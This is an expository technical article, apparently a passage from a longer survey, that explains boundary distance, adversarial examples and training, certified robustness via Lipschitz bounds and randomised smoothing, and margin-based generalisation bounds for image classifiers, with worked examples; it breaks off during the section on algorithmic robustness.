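# Distance to the decision boundary, adversarial robustness and generalisation

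## Boundaries, distances and perturbation budgets

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network that classifies photographs, for example, computes a score for every label ("cat", "lorry", "ship") and outputs the label with the highest score. This rule divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each label. The regions meet at the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal. A small change to an input can change its label only if the input is near this boundary.

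For networks with ordinary training, the decision boundary is often very close to the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, by moving each value in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The result was an adversarial example, which is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it is within a stated small distance of an original with a known label. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, which fits the model to deliberately perturbed inputs. The training procedure searches within a fixed size limit, the training budget, for the perturbation that most raises the model's loss (the penalty for poor predictions, which training reduces).

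We examine two claims about why this might help. One, the distance claim, is that a classifier whose boundary lies far from the data is both harder to attack and better on inputs outside its training set. In their survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, Guo and Zhang (2021) endorse both parts of this claim for deep networks.

According to the coverage claim, a larger training budget helps because it tests the model on more of the input space during training. Goodfellow and colleagues made a related point early on when they compared adversarial training to active learning, in which a model selects new points to be labelled.

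Both claims predict some benefit from a larger budget, so observing that benefit in an experiment is not enough to tell them apart. Doing so requires measuring distances.

### Measuring a change to an input

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length added to the image.

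The size of δ depends on the norm, which is the rule for turning the list into a single length. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets all 3,072 values change at once, each by up to eight steps on the 8-bit scale. Neither norm models human perception perfectly, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but each makes explicit which changes the attacker may make.

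The boundary distance of an input, which many papers call the input margin, is the length, in a stated norm, of the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. A distance given without its norm can be off by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of entries in the perturbation, because the L2 length is between 1 and √n times the L-infinity length. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55.

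### The distance for a linear classifier

The distance to the boundary has an exact formula for a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier computes a score s = w·x + b for an input x, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It picks the first class when s is positive and the second when s is negative, so s can be read as the first class's lead over the second. The boundary is the set of inputs where s = 0, so a perturbation δ moves x onto the boundary when w·δ = −s.

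How short can such a δ be? In the L2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂. Since |w·δ| has to equal |s|, the length of δ is at least |s|/‖w‖₂, and a step straight along the direction of w attains exactly that. In the L-infinity norm the most damaging use of a budget is to move every coordinate by the full amount, each in the direction that hurts. A change of ε in every coordinate then shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. So the two distances are

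L2 distance = |s| / ‖w‖₂

L-infinity distance = |s| / ‖w‖₁

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The L2 length of w is 5, so the L2 distance is 20/5 = 4, and the shortest path ends at (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. The absolute weights add up to 7, so the L-infinity distance is 20/7, or about 2.86. This path lowers both coordinates by the same amount and ends at (1/7, 8/7), a different point on the same boundary line. With more than two classes, the distance is the smallest value the formula gives across the rival classes.

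The choice of norm matters little in two dimensions but a great deal for a small colour image. Suppose the classifier has 3,072 weights, each equal to +1 or −1, and the attacker may change every colour value by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. Each change shifts the score by only 0.004. If the changes all match the signs of their weights, or all oppose them, the shifts add up to 3,072/255, about 12. An input with a score of 12 has an L-infinity distance of 12/3,072, or 1/256, so changing every value by one invisible step is enough to take it across the boundary. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about 0.22.

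Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general by the way small changes add up in a linear model. If the largest change to any single input is held fixed, the change in score grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They also showed this on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the linear calculation is exact. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, and 99% after each pixel was shifted by 0.25 in the worst direction. The shift is visible, but a person can still read the digits. Deep networks are not linear, so for them the argument is a hypothesis about local behaviour. Perturbations computed from a linear approximation fool deep networks too, which supports the hypothesis.

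The score margin of an input is the classifier's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. It can change without the boundary moving. Doubling w and b in the linear example above doubles the score margin from 20 to 40, but the input is still 4 away from the boundary. The parameter margin is the smallest score margin on the training set after dividing out the size of the network's weights, so this rescaling does not affect it. For a linear classifier that gets every training input right, dividing by ‖w‖₂ gives the smallest L2 distance from any training input to the boundary, which support vector machines maximise. In a deep network, dividing by the size of the weights does not give this distance, and a large parameter margin may or may not go with a large boundary distance.

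When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change which inputs are closest to it. With a linear classifier, the order stays the same because every distance is multiplied by the same constant. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, constructed points that all lie at L2 distance 1 from a parabola but at different L-infinity distances from it. A classifier with this parabola as its boundary is therefore equally robust at all of these points in L2, but not in L-infinity.

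### Robust accuracy is a distribution of distances

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the test budget. The test budget is the largest perturbation the attacker may use when the trained model is evaluated.

Boundary distance and robust accuracy hold the same information in two forms. Give each test input a number d: its boundary distance if the classifier labels it correctly, and zero if the classifier is already wrong. A correct input with distance d survives every perturbation shorter than d and fails for some perturbation at d or barely beyond. (Counting a tie as a failure settles the edge case.) An input therefore survives a test budget ε exactly when d is greater than ε, and

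robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with d > ε

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula. The formula implies that robust accuracy cannot rise as the test budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use every perturbation that a smaller budget allowed. At a budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, except for rare inputs that are exactly tied between classes.

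The area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget equals the mean distance to the decision boundary over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. This is because a correctly classified input at distance d counts as robust for budgets from 0 to d, and so contributes d to the total before averaging. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) instead defines a classifier's robustness as the mean distance to the nearest change of label, without reference to the true label, so a misclassified input far from the boundary raises the average.

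The mean distance can be misleading even when misclassified inputs are counted as having distance zero. For example, two classifiers that each misclassify one of five test inputs could have distances of 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 (classifier A) and 0, 1, 1, 1, 13 (classifier B).

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at budget 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at budget 2 | 80% | 20% |
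| Robust accuracy at budget 5 | 0% | 20% |
| Mean distance | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Median distance | 3 | 1 |

B has the larger mean distance because of a single input. At a test budget of 2, classifier A still classifies four of the five inputs correctly, while B classifies only one correctly. At a budget of 5, A classifies none correctly and B still classifies that one. A has the larger median, which *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reads off the curve at the point where error reaches 50%. Inputs therefore lie farther from B's boundary on average, but this is false for most individual inputs, so any claim that links distance to robustness has to name the summary statistic it uses.

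A classifier that outputs "cat" for every input shows the weakness of the mean. It has no decision boundary, so on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is 10% at every budget, and the area under its curve of robust accuracy against budget is infinite. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove a matching result for certified radii, which are proven lower bounds on boundary distance.

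Crossing curves also occur outside toy examples. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attack. Among four training methods meant to give robustness, adversarial training ranked first at a test budget of 1/255 (62% robust accuracy), third at 4/255 (32%) and last at 8/255 (8%). A rival method that trains on a provable bound on the loss scored 57%, 43% and 27% at the same budgets. Scionis and colleagues found similar instability in newer defences. When they moved the L2 test budget away from the benchmark's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

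These measured curves rely on attacks because deep networks have no distance formula like the one for linear classifiers. An attack searches for a short perturbation that changes the label. The length of any perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the true distance, since a shorter one may exist. A poor search can therefore make a model look farther from its boundary than it is, so the measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low.

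### Training budget and test budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form as a min-max problem, one optimisation nested inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the true label of x, L is the loss and ε is the perturbation budget used in training. The inner maximization attacks the current model, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. When ε is zero, the objective reduces to ordinary training.

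Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back inside the budget if the step left it, and repeats. Their CIFAR-10 training used seven steps of size 2 within an L-infinity budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same budget. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

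In that comparison the training and test budgets were both 8, and much of the literature reports such matched pairs. Changing the training budget produces a different model with a different boundary, while changing the test budget leaves the model and its boundary unchanged and only selects a different point on its curve. If the model in one paper is trained and tested at 4/255 and the model in another at 8/255, the difference between their robust accuracies mixes the two effects.

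Mądry and colleagues also tested their models at budgets other than the one used in training. Accuracy was equal or better at every smaller budget, as it must be for any model, because robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the accuracy of the model trained at 0.3 fell sharply just beyond 0.3. Risse and colleagues saw a related bend near the training budget in networks trained adversarially with an added penalty on small distances, on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images. They suggest that the training procedure may have moved the boundary to just past the budget and left it there. This is plausible because the min-max objective has no term for inputs outside the budget, although lowering the loss inside the budget can still push the boundary further out.

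The distance between classes also limits the budget against which a classifier can be robust. An attacker who may change each MNIST pixel by 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey image, and whatever label a classifier gives that image will be wrong for most digits. More generally, no classifier can keep every input farther from an error than half the class separation, which is the smallest distance between inputs of different classes. The point halfway between the two closest such inputs gets one label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

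The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance on test inputs from the same source. The robust gap is the same difference measured under attack. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that earlier work found a much larger gap under adversarial training than under ordinary training. A model can have a small gap and still perform badly. The classifier that outputs "cat" for every input has almost no gap, but it is wrong nine times out of ten. "Better generalisation" can mean a smaller gap or a higher test accuracy, and a method may achieve either one without the other.

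## When a large margin guarantees robustness

For a linear classifier, dividing the score by the length of the weight vector gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a deep network, dividing the score margin by a limit on how fast that margin can change as the input moves gives a lower bound on the distance. Without such a limit, a large score margin does not guarantee that the boundary is far away.

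### From a score margin to a certified radius

The limit on how fast a function can change is its Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Any L that satisfies this inequality will do for a guarantee, though the smallest one gives the best guarantee.

Take a classifier that picks the first of two classes when f(x) is positive and the second when it is negative. Suppose f(x) is positive and a perturbation δ is shorter than f(x)/L. The score can fall by at most L‖δ‖, which is less than f(x), so

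f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − L‖δ‖ > 0

and the label stays the same. The mirror-image argument covers negative scores. The boundary distance of x is therefore at least |f(x)|/L, which makes |f(x)|/L a certified radius. In the earlier linear example with w = (3, 4), L is 5 and the score is 20, so the certified radius is 4. That is also the exact distance, because a linear score falls at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Most other scores do not, and for them the bound is too short.

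With more than two classes, the quantity that matters is the gap between the two highest scores, or logits. For a correctly classified input this gap is the score margin. Suppose the whole list of logits is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, so that an input change of length ‖δ‖ moves the list by at most L‖δ‖. A move of length 1 closes the gap fastest when it lowers the top logit by 1/√2 and raises the runner-up by 1/√2, which closes the gap by √2. The label therefore cannot change within

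certified radius = gap / (√2 L)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) generalises the guarantee to other norms. If L instead bounds each logit's rate of change separately, the top logit can fall by L‖δ‖ while another rises by the same amount, so the margin must be divided by 2L.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived a bound of this kind from the steepest gradient of the difference between two logits near the input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) stated it with a Lipschitz constant and trained networks to enlarge the resulting radius. A local constant, valid only within some distance r of the input, is usually much smaller than a global one, because the steepest part of the function may be far away. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) proves the local form, in which the label cannot change within a radius equal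 to the smaller of r and the gap divided by the local constant of the logit differences. The cap at r is necessary because the local constant does not bound the function beyond r.

A certified radius guarantees only that the predicted label is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified ball, as Brau and colleagues point out. The usual summary is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at the chosen budget.

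### Multiplying every score by ten

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 makes every score margin ten times larger. As in the linear example with doubled weights, the boundary stays where it was, because ties remain ties. Here is what happens to one input with logits 5, 3 and 1, in a network with L = 4:

| | Original network | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 3, 1 | 50, 30, 10 |
| Score margin | 2 | 20 |
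| Lipschitz constant | 4 | 40 |
| Certified radius | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Probability given to the top class | 87% | over 99.9999% |

The Lipschitz constant grows by the same factor as the margin, so the certified radius does not change. The probability in the last row does change, because it comes from the softmax, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities. The rescaling therefore lowers the loss on correctly classified training inputs and makes the network look more confident without making it more robust.

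Multiplying every score by the same positive constant preserves the order of the inputs by score margin. If the multiplier varies from input to input, the order can change. A positive multiplier does not change which class scores highest, so two networks can have exactly the same boundary and still rank the same inputs in opposite orders by score margin.

Dividing the margin by a measure of sensitivity removes the effect of rescaling. Khazem did this for a training method that adds two penalties to the usual loss, one for score margins below 1 and one for predictions that change under mild noise or blur. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, the mean score margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64, while the typical norm of the logit vector rose only from 12.4 to 13.1, so rescaling explains little of the gain. Estimated sensitivity fell from 4.87 to 3.52, and the ratio of margin to sensitivity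 rose from 0.47 to 1.03. These figures warrant some caution because Khazem reports the same two margins for both a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-Tiny.

The ratio is also not a certified radius. Khazem estimated sensitivity by adding random noise to each input ten times and averaging the change in the logits per unit of noise, but an attacker picks the worst direction. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights, the worst direction moved the score about fifty times as far as a typical random one, so an average over random noise could underestimate the worst case by a similar factor. Khazem therefore does not claim certified robustness, and tested the networks on blur, weather effects and similar corruptions instead of attacks.

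### Bounding the distance from above and below

Certificates give a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and successful attacks give an upper bound. DeepFool (2016) finds short perturbations by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current point, using the linear formula to step to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeating until the label changes. Projected gradient descent searches within a fixed perturbation budget, so a success at 8/255 shows only that the distance is at most 8/255.

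A one-dimensional score illustrates both bounds. Let f(x) = x² − 1, so the score at the input x = 3 is 8. The nearest boundary point is x = 1, at a distance of 2. The slope at 3 is 6, so DeepFool first moves 8/6 to about 1.67, then to 1.13 and 1.01, converging to the correct boundary point. A crude attack that tried only x = 0 would also change the label, but would give an upper bound of 3. For the lower bound, the slope is at most 8 within distance 1 of the input, so the certified radius is the smaller of 1 and 8/8, which is 1. This is the largest radius the argument can certify, and it is half the true distance. A wider interval would include steeper slopes, which lower the second term, and a narrower one would lower the first.

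The true distance is usually impractical to compute for deep networks. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and the distance formula applies. But k units have up to 2^k patterns, and the nearest boundary point could lie in the region for any of them. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that deciding whether a ReLU network keeps its label throughout a given ball is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. A program that could decide this quickly could also be used to find the distance, because each call would halve the interval of possible distances.

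Some lower bounds on the distance to the decision boundary take little compute, but they can be very loose. The simplest uses the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants as the constant for the whole network. In L2, a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. The spectral norm also appears in the generalisation bounds of the next section. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 100. The certified radius is then a hundred times smaller than the one the true constant would give.

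If an input has a certified radius of 0.2 and a known attack of length 1.0, its distance to the decision boundary is between 0.2 and 1.0. The attack may be weak, the certificate may be loose, or both, and the size of the gap isn't enough to tell which. Over a test set, certified robust accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under any particular attack. Most boundary distances reported for adversarially trained networks come from attacks alone, so a training method that only makes adversarial examples harder to find can appear to have moved the boundary farther from the inputs.

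### Certifying by adding noise

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around a network, without having to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. To classify an input x, the new classifier makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy, runs the original network on them and returns the most common label. The original network can have any architecture, because the method uses only its outputs.

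Let p be the probability that the original network gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every perturbation with L2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived this radius in 2019.

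Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The original network gives the winning label on a region of the input space that contains a share p of the old cloud. That region may contain a smaller share of the new cloud, and the drop is largest when the region has a flat edge perpendicular to δ. The winning label's share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. Thus σ Φ⁻¹(p) acts like a score with Lipschitz constant 1, and the certificate is again a score divided by its maximum rate of change.

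The procedure estimates a lower limit for p from the votes, because the exact value is unknown. If all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius is about 1.91. A hundred times the computation therefore increases the radius by just over half, and the guarantee still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

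More noise increases the certified radius only if the vote share p does not fall too far. If p for a photograph is 0.999 at σ = 0.25, 0.99 at σ = 0.5 and 0.80 at σ = 1, the radii are 0.77, 1.16 and 0.84, so the middle setting gives the largest radius. For other photographs, the heaviest noise would hide the object and the vote would go to the wrong label. Raising σ therefore tends to certify larger radii on inputs that remain easy to classify and to lower clean accuracy overall.

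The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network's boundary may be very close to the same photograph, and smoothing doesn't move it. The radius is also measured in the L2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers every L-infinity perturbation up to 1.16/√3,072, or about 5/255.

### When the score margin puts inputs in the right order

Certifying robustness from the score margin requires a bound on how fast the scores change, but a weaker use of the margin requires only that inputs with larger margins lie farther from the boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network with this property margin-consistent, taking the margin to be the gap between the two highest logits. They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every attack budget, some cut-off on this gap separates the inputs an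 attacker can flip from those the attacker cannot. If two inputs are in the wrong order, no cut-off works for a budget between their two distances.

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee this property. It ensures that an input close to the boundary has a small gap, but an input far from the boundary may also have a small gap if the scores change slowly around it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the rankings match.

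Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 robustly trained networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, using L-infinity distances found by an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks and between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13 CIFAR-100 networks. A τ of 0.75 means the two rankings agree on the order of about seven in eight pairs of inputs. The distances are upper bounds, but on CIFAR-10 the share of correctly classified images beyond 8/255 differed from the robust accuracy under a standard suite of attacks by only 1.3 percentage points on average.

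The two exceptions had τ of 0.28 and 0.43. Both came from methods that explicitly try to increase boundary distance, one by Ding and colleagues, the other by Xu and colleagues. The network from Xu and colleagues was among the most robust in the comparison, with 63.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. So a network can keep its boundary well away from the data even when its score margins are a poor guide to which inputs are safe. A cut-off set to catch 95% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images also flagged about 83% of the safe ones for these two networks, compared with 13% to 33% for the rest.

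Training for distance does not necessarily destroy the ranking, since a version of the Ding network trained for L2 reached a τ of 0.66. The two exceptional networks also had some information about distance in their last layer of internal features that the logit gap did not capture. A small additional network trained to predict distance from those features raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the rankings match when the layers before the final one roughly preserve distances in the directions that lead to the boundary. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not establish it.

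For networks that have the property, using the logit gap saves a great deal of computation. A cut-off set by attacking only 500 images closely estimated robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images. The result is an estimate from attacks and does not certify any individual input. It also has little bearing on ordinary training, which leaves nearly every input so close to the boundary that attacks within the usual perturbation budgets succeed.

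### Using the margin to detect attacks

An attack with a small budget cannot move an input far past the decision boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use this to derive a rule for refusing suspicious inputs. If an attacker moved a clean input by at most ε and changed its label, the logit gaps of the clean and attacked inputs add up to at most √2 L ε. The defender sees only the attacked input, so the safe course is to assume the clean gap is zero and refuse every input with a gap below √2 L ε.

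With a correct global L, this rule catches every successful L2 attack within the budget, but it also raises false alarms on clean inputs near the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction, Zhang and colleagues report that the rule refused 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. A comparison detector that refuses inputs with a certified radius below the budget had false-alarm rates of 22% to 100%. In theory the two rules are the same, since a gap below √2 L ε is equivalent to a certified radius below ε. The difference presumably comes from how each calculates the radius, not from a stronger guarantee.

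Ordinary pretrained networks have no useful global L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one. Their detector perturbs the incoming input and measures how quickly the gap shrinks. A second version measures from a nearby point where the gap is locally largest. On two standard networks for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this second version refused at least 99% of the attacks in the main tests. Zhang and colleagues count 63% to 80% of the attacks as formally certified. But checking whether an attack is certified requires the original clean input, which is available to a researcher after the experiment but not to a defender facing a live input.

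The certified share also depended on the attack. When the attack was designed to maximise the gap in the wrong class, the share on ImageNet fell to between 12% and 33%, although the detector still rejected at least 97% of the successful attacks. A more conservative estimate of L restored the share to above 90%, but it caused more false alarms and required more computation.

The experiment also compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. The second detector refused 93.6% of clean images with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 0.5. After adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5, it refused 32.2% of clean images and still caught over 99% of attacks. We would expect this if adversarial training enlarges the margins of clean images relative to the network's sensitivity, but the detector's local estimates do not prove that the boundary moved.

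### What certification had reached by 2026

The most direct way to make a large margin guarantee robustness is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. Multiplying the logits by 10 would then break this limit, and every increase in the score margin lengthens the certified radius. Designers usually enforce the limit with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing lengths. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants then stays at 1, so the bound does not loosen with depth as it does in an ordinary network.

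For years this approach worked only for small networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most earlier systems had 32 million parameters or fewer and that adding more soon stopped helping. Its design reaches one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improves certified robust accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an L2 radius of 1. Two changes made this possible. The training procedure updates each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, which keeps the matrix very nearly orthogonal without a computationally heavy correction at every step. The network also mixes information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some of its features sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that, among convolutions that process each channel separately and wrap around at the image's edges, only such shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all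 distances.

An L2 radius of 1 is still a modest guarantee for a large photograph. A colour image at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally stays within the radius only if each change is at most about two thirds of one 8-bit step. The L2 radius would have to be about 6 to cover an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs, but it is limited by the number of runs each input needs. Using 512 noisy copies per image, Zhang and colleagues needed about 3.8 seconds to process each ImageNet photograph on a single V100 graphics processor. Exact verification scales worst of the three. In 2024 Ngnawé and colleagues put its practical limit at about 100,000 activations, and noted that faster, approximate verifiers still did not work well on wide image networks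 and large transformers.

Lipschitz certificates are particularly hard to obtain for standard transformers because their attention layers, which let every part of the input influence every other part, may have no finite global Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt avoids attention for this reason. Zhang and colleagues describe the numerical bounds for ordinary pretrained networks as vacuous, and they consider certification less mature for object detection, segmentation and systems that combine several kinds of input than for image classification.

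## Why a large margin should improve generalisation

A certified radius guarantees that small changes to one input leave its label alone. A new photograph of a cat is not a small change to any training photograph, so connecting margins with performance on unseen data takes a different argument. That argument comes from generalisation bounds, which are inequalities that hold with high probability over the random draw of the training set:

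test error ≤ training error + complexity term

The complexity term measures how easily the classifiers under consideration could fit the training set by luck. If a large margin makes this term small, low training error implies low test error.

### The margin bound for linear classifiers

The argument began with linear classifiers such as support vector machines. Vapnik introduced large-margin linear classifiers in 1982, and Shawe-Taylor and colleagues proved the first rigorous generalisation bounds for them in 1998, as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky recount in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017).

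A common modern proof uses Rademacher complexity. Each training input gets a label of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and we find the classifier in a given class whose scores best match those labels. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average quality of this best match over many rounds of random labels. A class that matches random labels well could also match the real labels without having learned anything.

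For a linear classifier, let the score be w·x with ‖w‖₂ at most 1, and let every input have length at most r. The w that best matches the random signs points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its sign. The quality of the match is the length of that sum divided by the number of inputs, n. Random signs make most of the sum cancel, so its average length is at most r√n and the complexity is at most r/√n.

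The margin enters through the loss. Choose a threshold γ, and let the loss be 1 for a misclassified input, 0 for an input with a score margin of γ or more, and a straight line in between. The slope of that line is 1/γ, which multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ. Putting this into the general theorem that Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett restate in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

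test error ≤ share of training inputs with margin below γ + 2(r/γ)/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

When ‖w‖₂ is exactly 1, a correctly classified input's score margin equals its L2 distance to the boundary, so γ stands for both.

Suppose the data radius is ten times the margin and there are 10,000 training examples. The complexity term is then 2 × 10/100 = 0.2. Doubling the margin halves it to 0.1, and the same reduction at the original margin would take 40,000 examples. The last term is about 0.04 at 95% confidence, so if every training input is classified correctly with at least the original margin, the test error is at most 24%.

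This bound does not include the number of values in each input, so the complexity term is 0.2 whether an input has two values or two million. This is a large part of the appeal of margins. A few training inputs close to the boundary add little to the bound. If 3% of them fall short of the doubled threshold, the first two terms add up to 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.13, which is still less than 0.2.

But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error. Of two classifiers with bounds of 24% and 14%, the one with the higher bound may have the lower test error. The distance claim requires that moving the boundary away from the data lowers the error itself, and no bound of this form implies that.

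### Dividing a network's score margin by its weights

In a deep network, the raw score margin predicts generalisation poorly. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 once with the real labels and once with random ones. The two networks had similar distributions of score margins on their training sets, even though a network that fits random labels can only guess on new images. Dividing the margins by a measure of the size of the weights separated the distributions, and the network trained on random labels had the smaller values.

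The measure comes from their bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

test error ≤ share of training inputs with score margin at most γ + (r/γ) × R/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

The middle term is the linear one multiplied by R, the spectral complexity of the network. For a ReLU network with weight matrices A₁ to A_L,

R = ‖A₁‖ × ‖A₂‖ × … × ‖A_L‖ × correction factor

where ‖A‖ is a layer's spectral norm. The correction factor compares each layer's spectral norm with the summed lengths of its rows, and it grows with depth and with the number of directions that each layer uses.

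The margin is divided by a product of spectral norms so that rescaling a layer's weights does not change the ratio of margin to R. Suppose three layers have spectral norms 2, 3 and 1, so the product is 6. If the layers have no added constants, multiplying the middle layer's weights by 10 multiplies every score, and therefore the margin, by 10. The product rises to 60 and the correction factor stays the same, so the ratio does not change. A sum of the norms would have risen only from 6 to 33, making the rescaled network look better than the original.

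The product is also an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, which connects this bound to the certified radius in the previous section. In the basic version of the bound, the correction factor is never below 1, so an input's L2 distance to the boundary is at least its score margin divided by √2 R. A large normalised margin therefore guarantees a distant boundary, but a network can have a distant boundary and still get a poor generalisation bound. This can happen in the earlier example of two layers that undo each other's stretching, where the product was 100 but the true Lipschitz constant was 1.

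Bartlett and colleagues blur the difference between score margin and input distance when they describe the margin as how far an input must move before its label changes. In a small test they offer as support, uniform noise at scale 0.15 flipped 5.86% of labels among the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins and 0.04% among images with high margins. So the score margin gave some indication of sensitivity to random noise, though not necessarily to adversarial attacks.

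A better proof of the same type could not remove the product of norms, because Bartlett and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of the set of all ReLU networks with a given product grows at least in proportion to that product. They have no matching result for the correction factor, so a better proof might remove it.

### Counting cells around the training data

A separate line of theory uses boundary distance directly. It is based on algorithmic robustness, a property that Xu and Mannor defined and that *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) applied to deep classifiers.

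Suppose a network classifies every training input correctly, and each one is more than γ from the decision boundary. Cover the input space with balls of radius γ/2, trim the overlaps so that each input belongs to exactly one cell, and make a separate copy of every cell for each true label. Two inputs in the same cell are at most γ apart, so any input that shares a cell with a training input gets the same prediction. The two inputs also have the same true label, so the prediction is correct. The network can therefore make mistakes only in cells that contain no training input.

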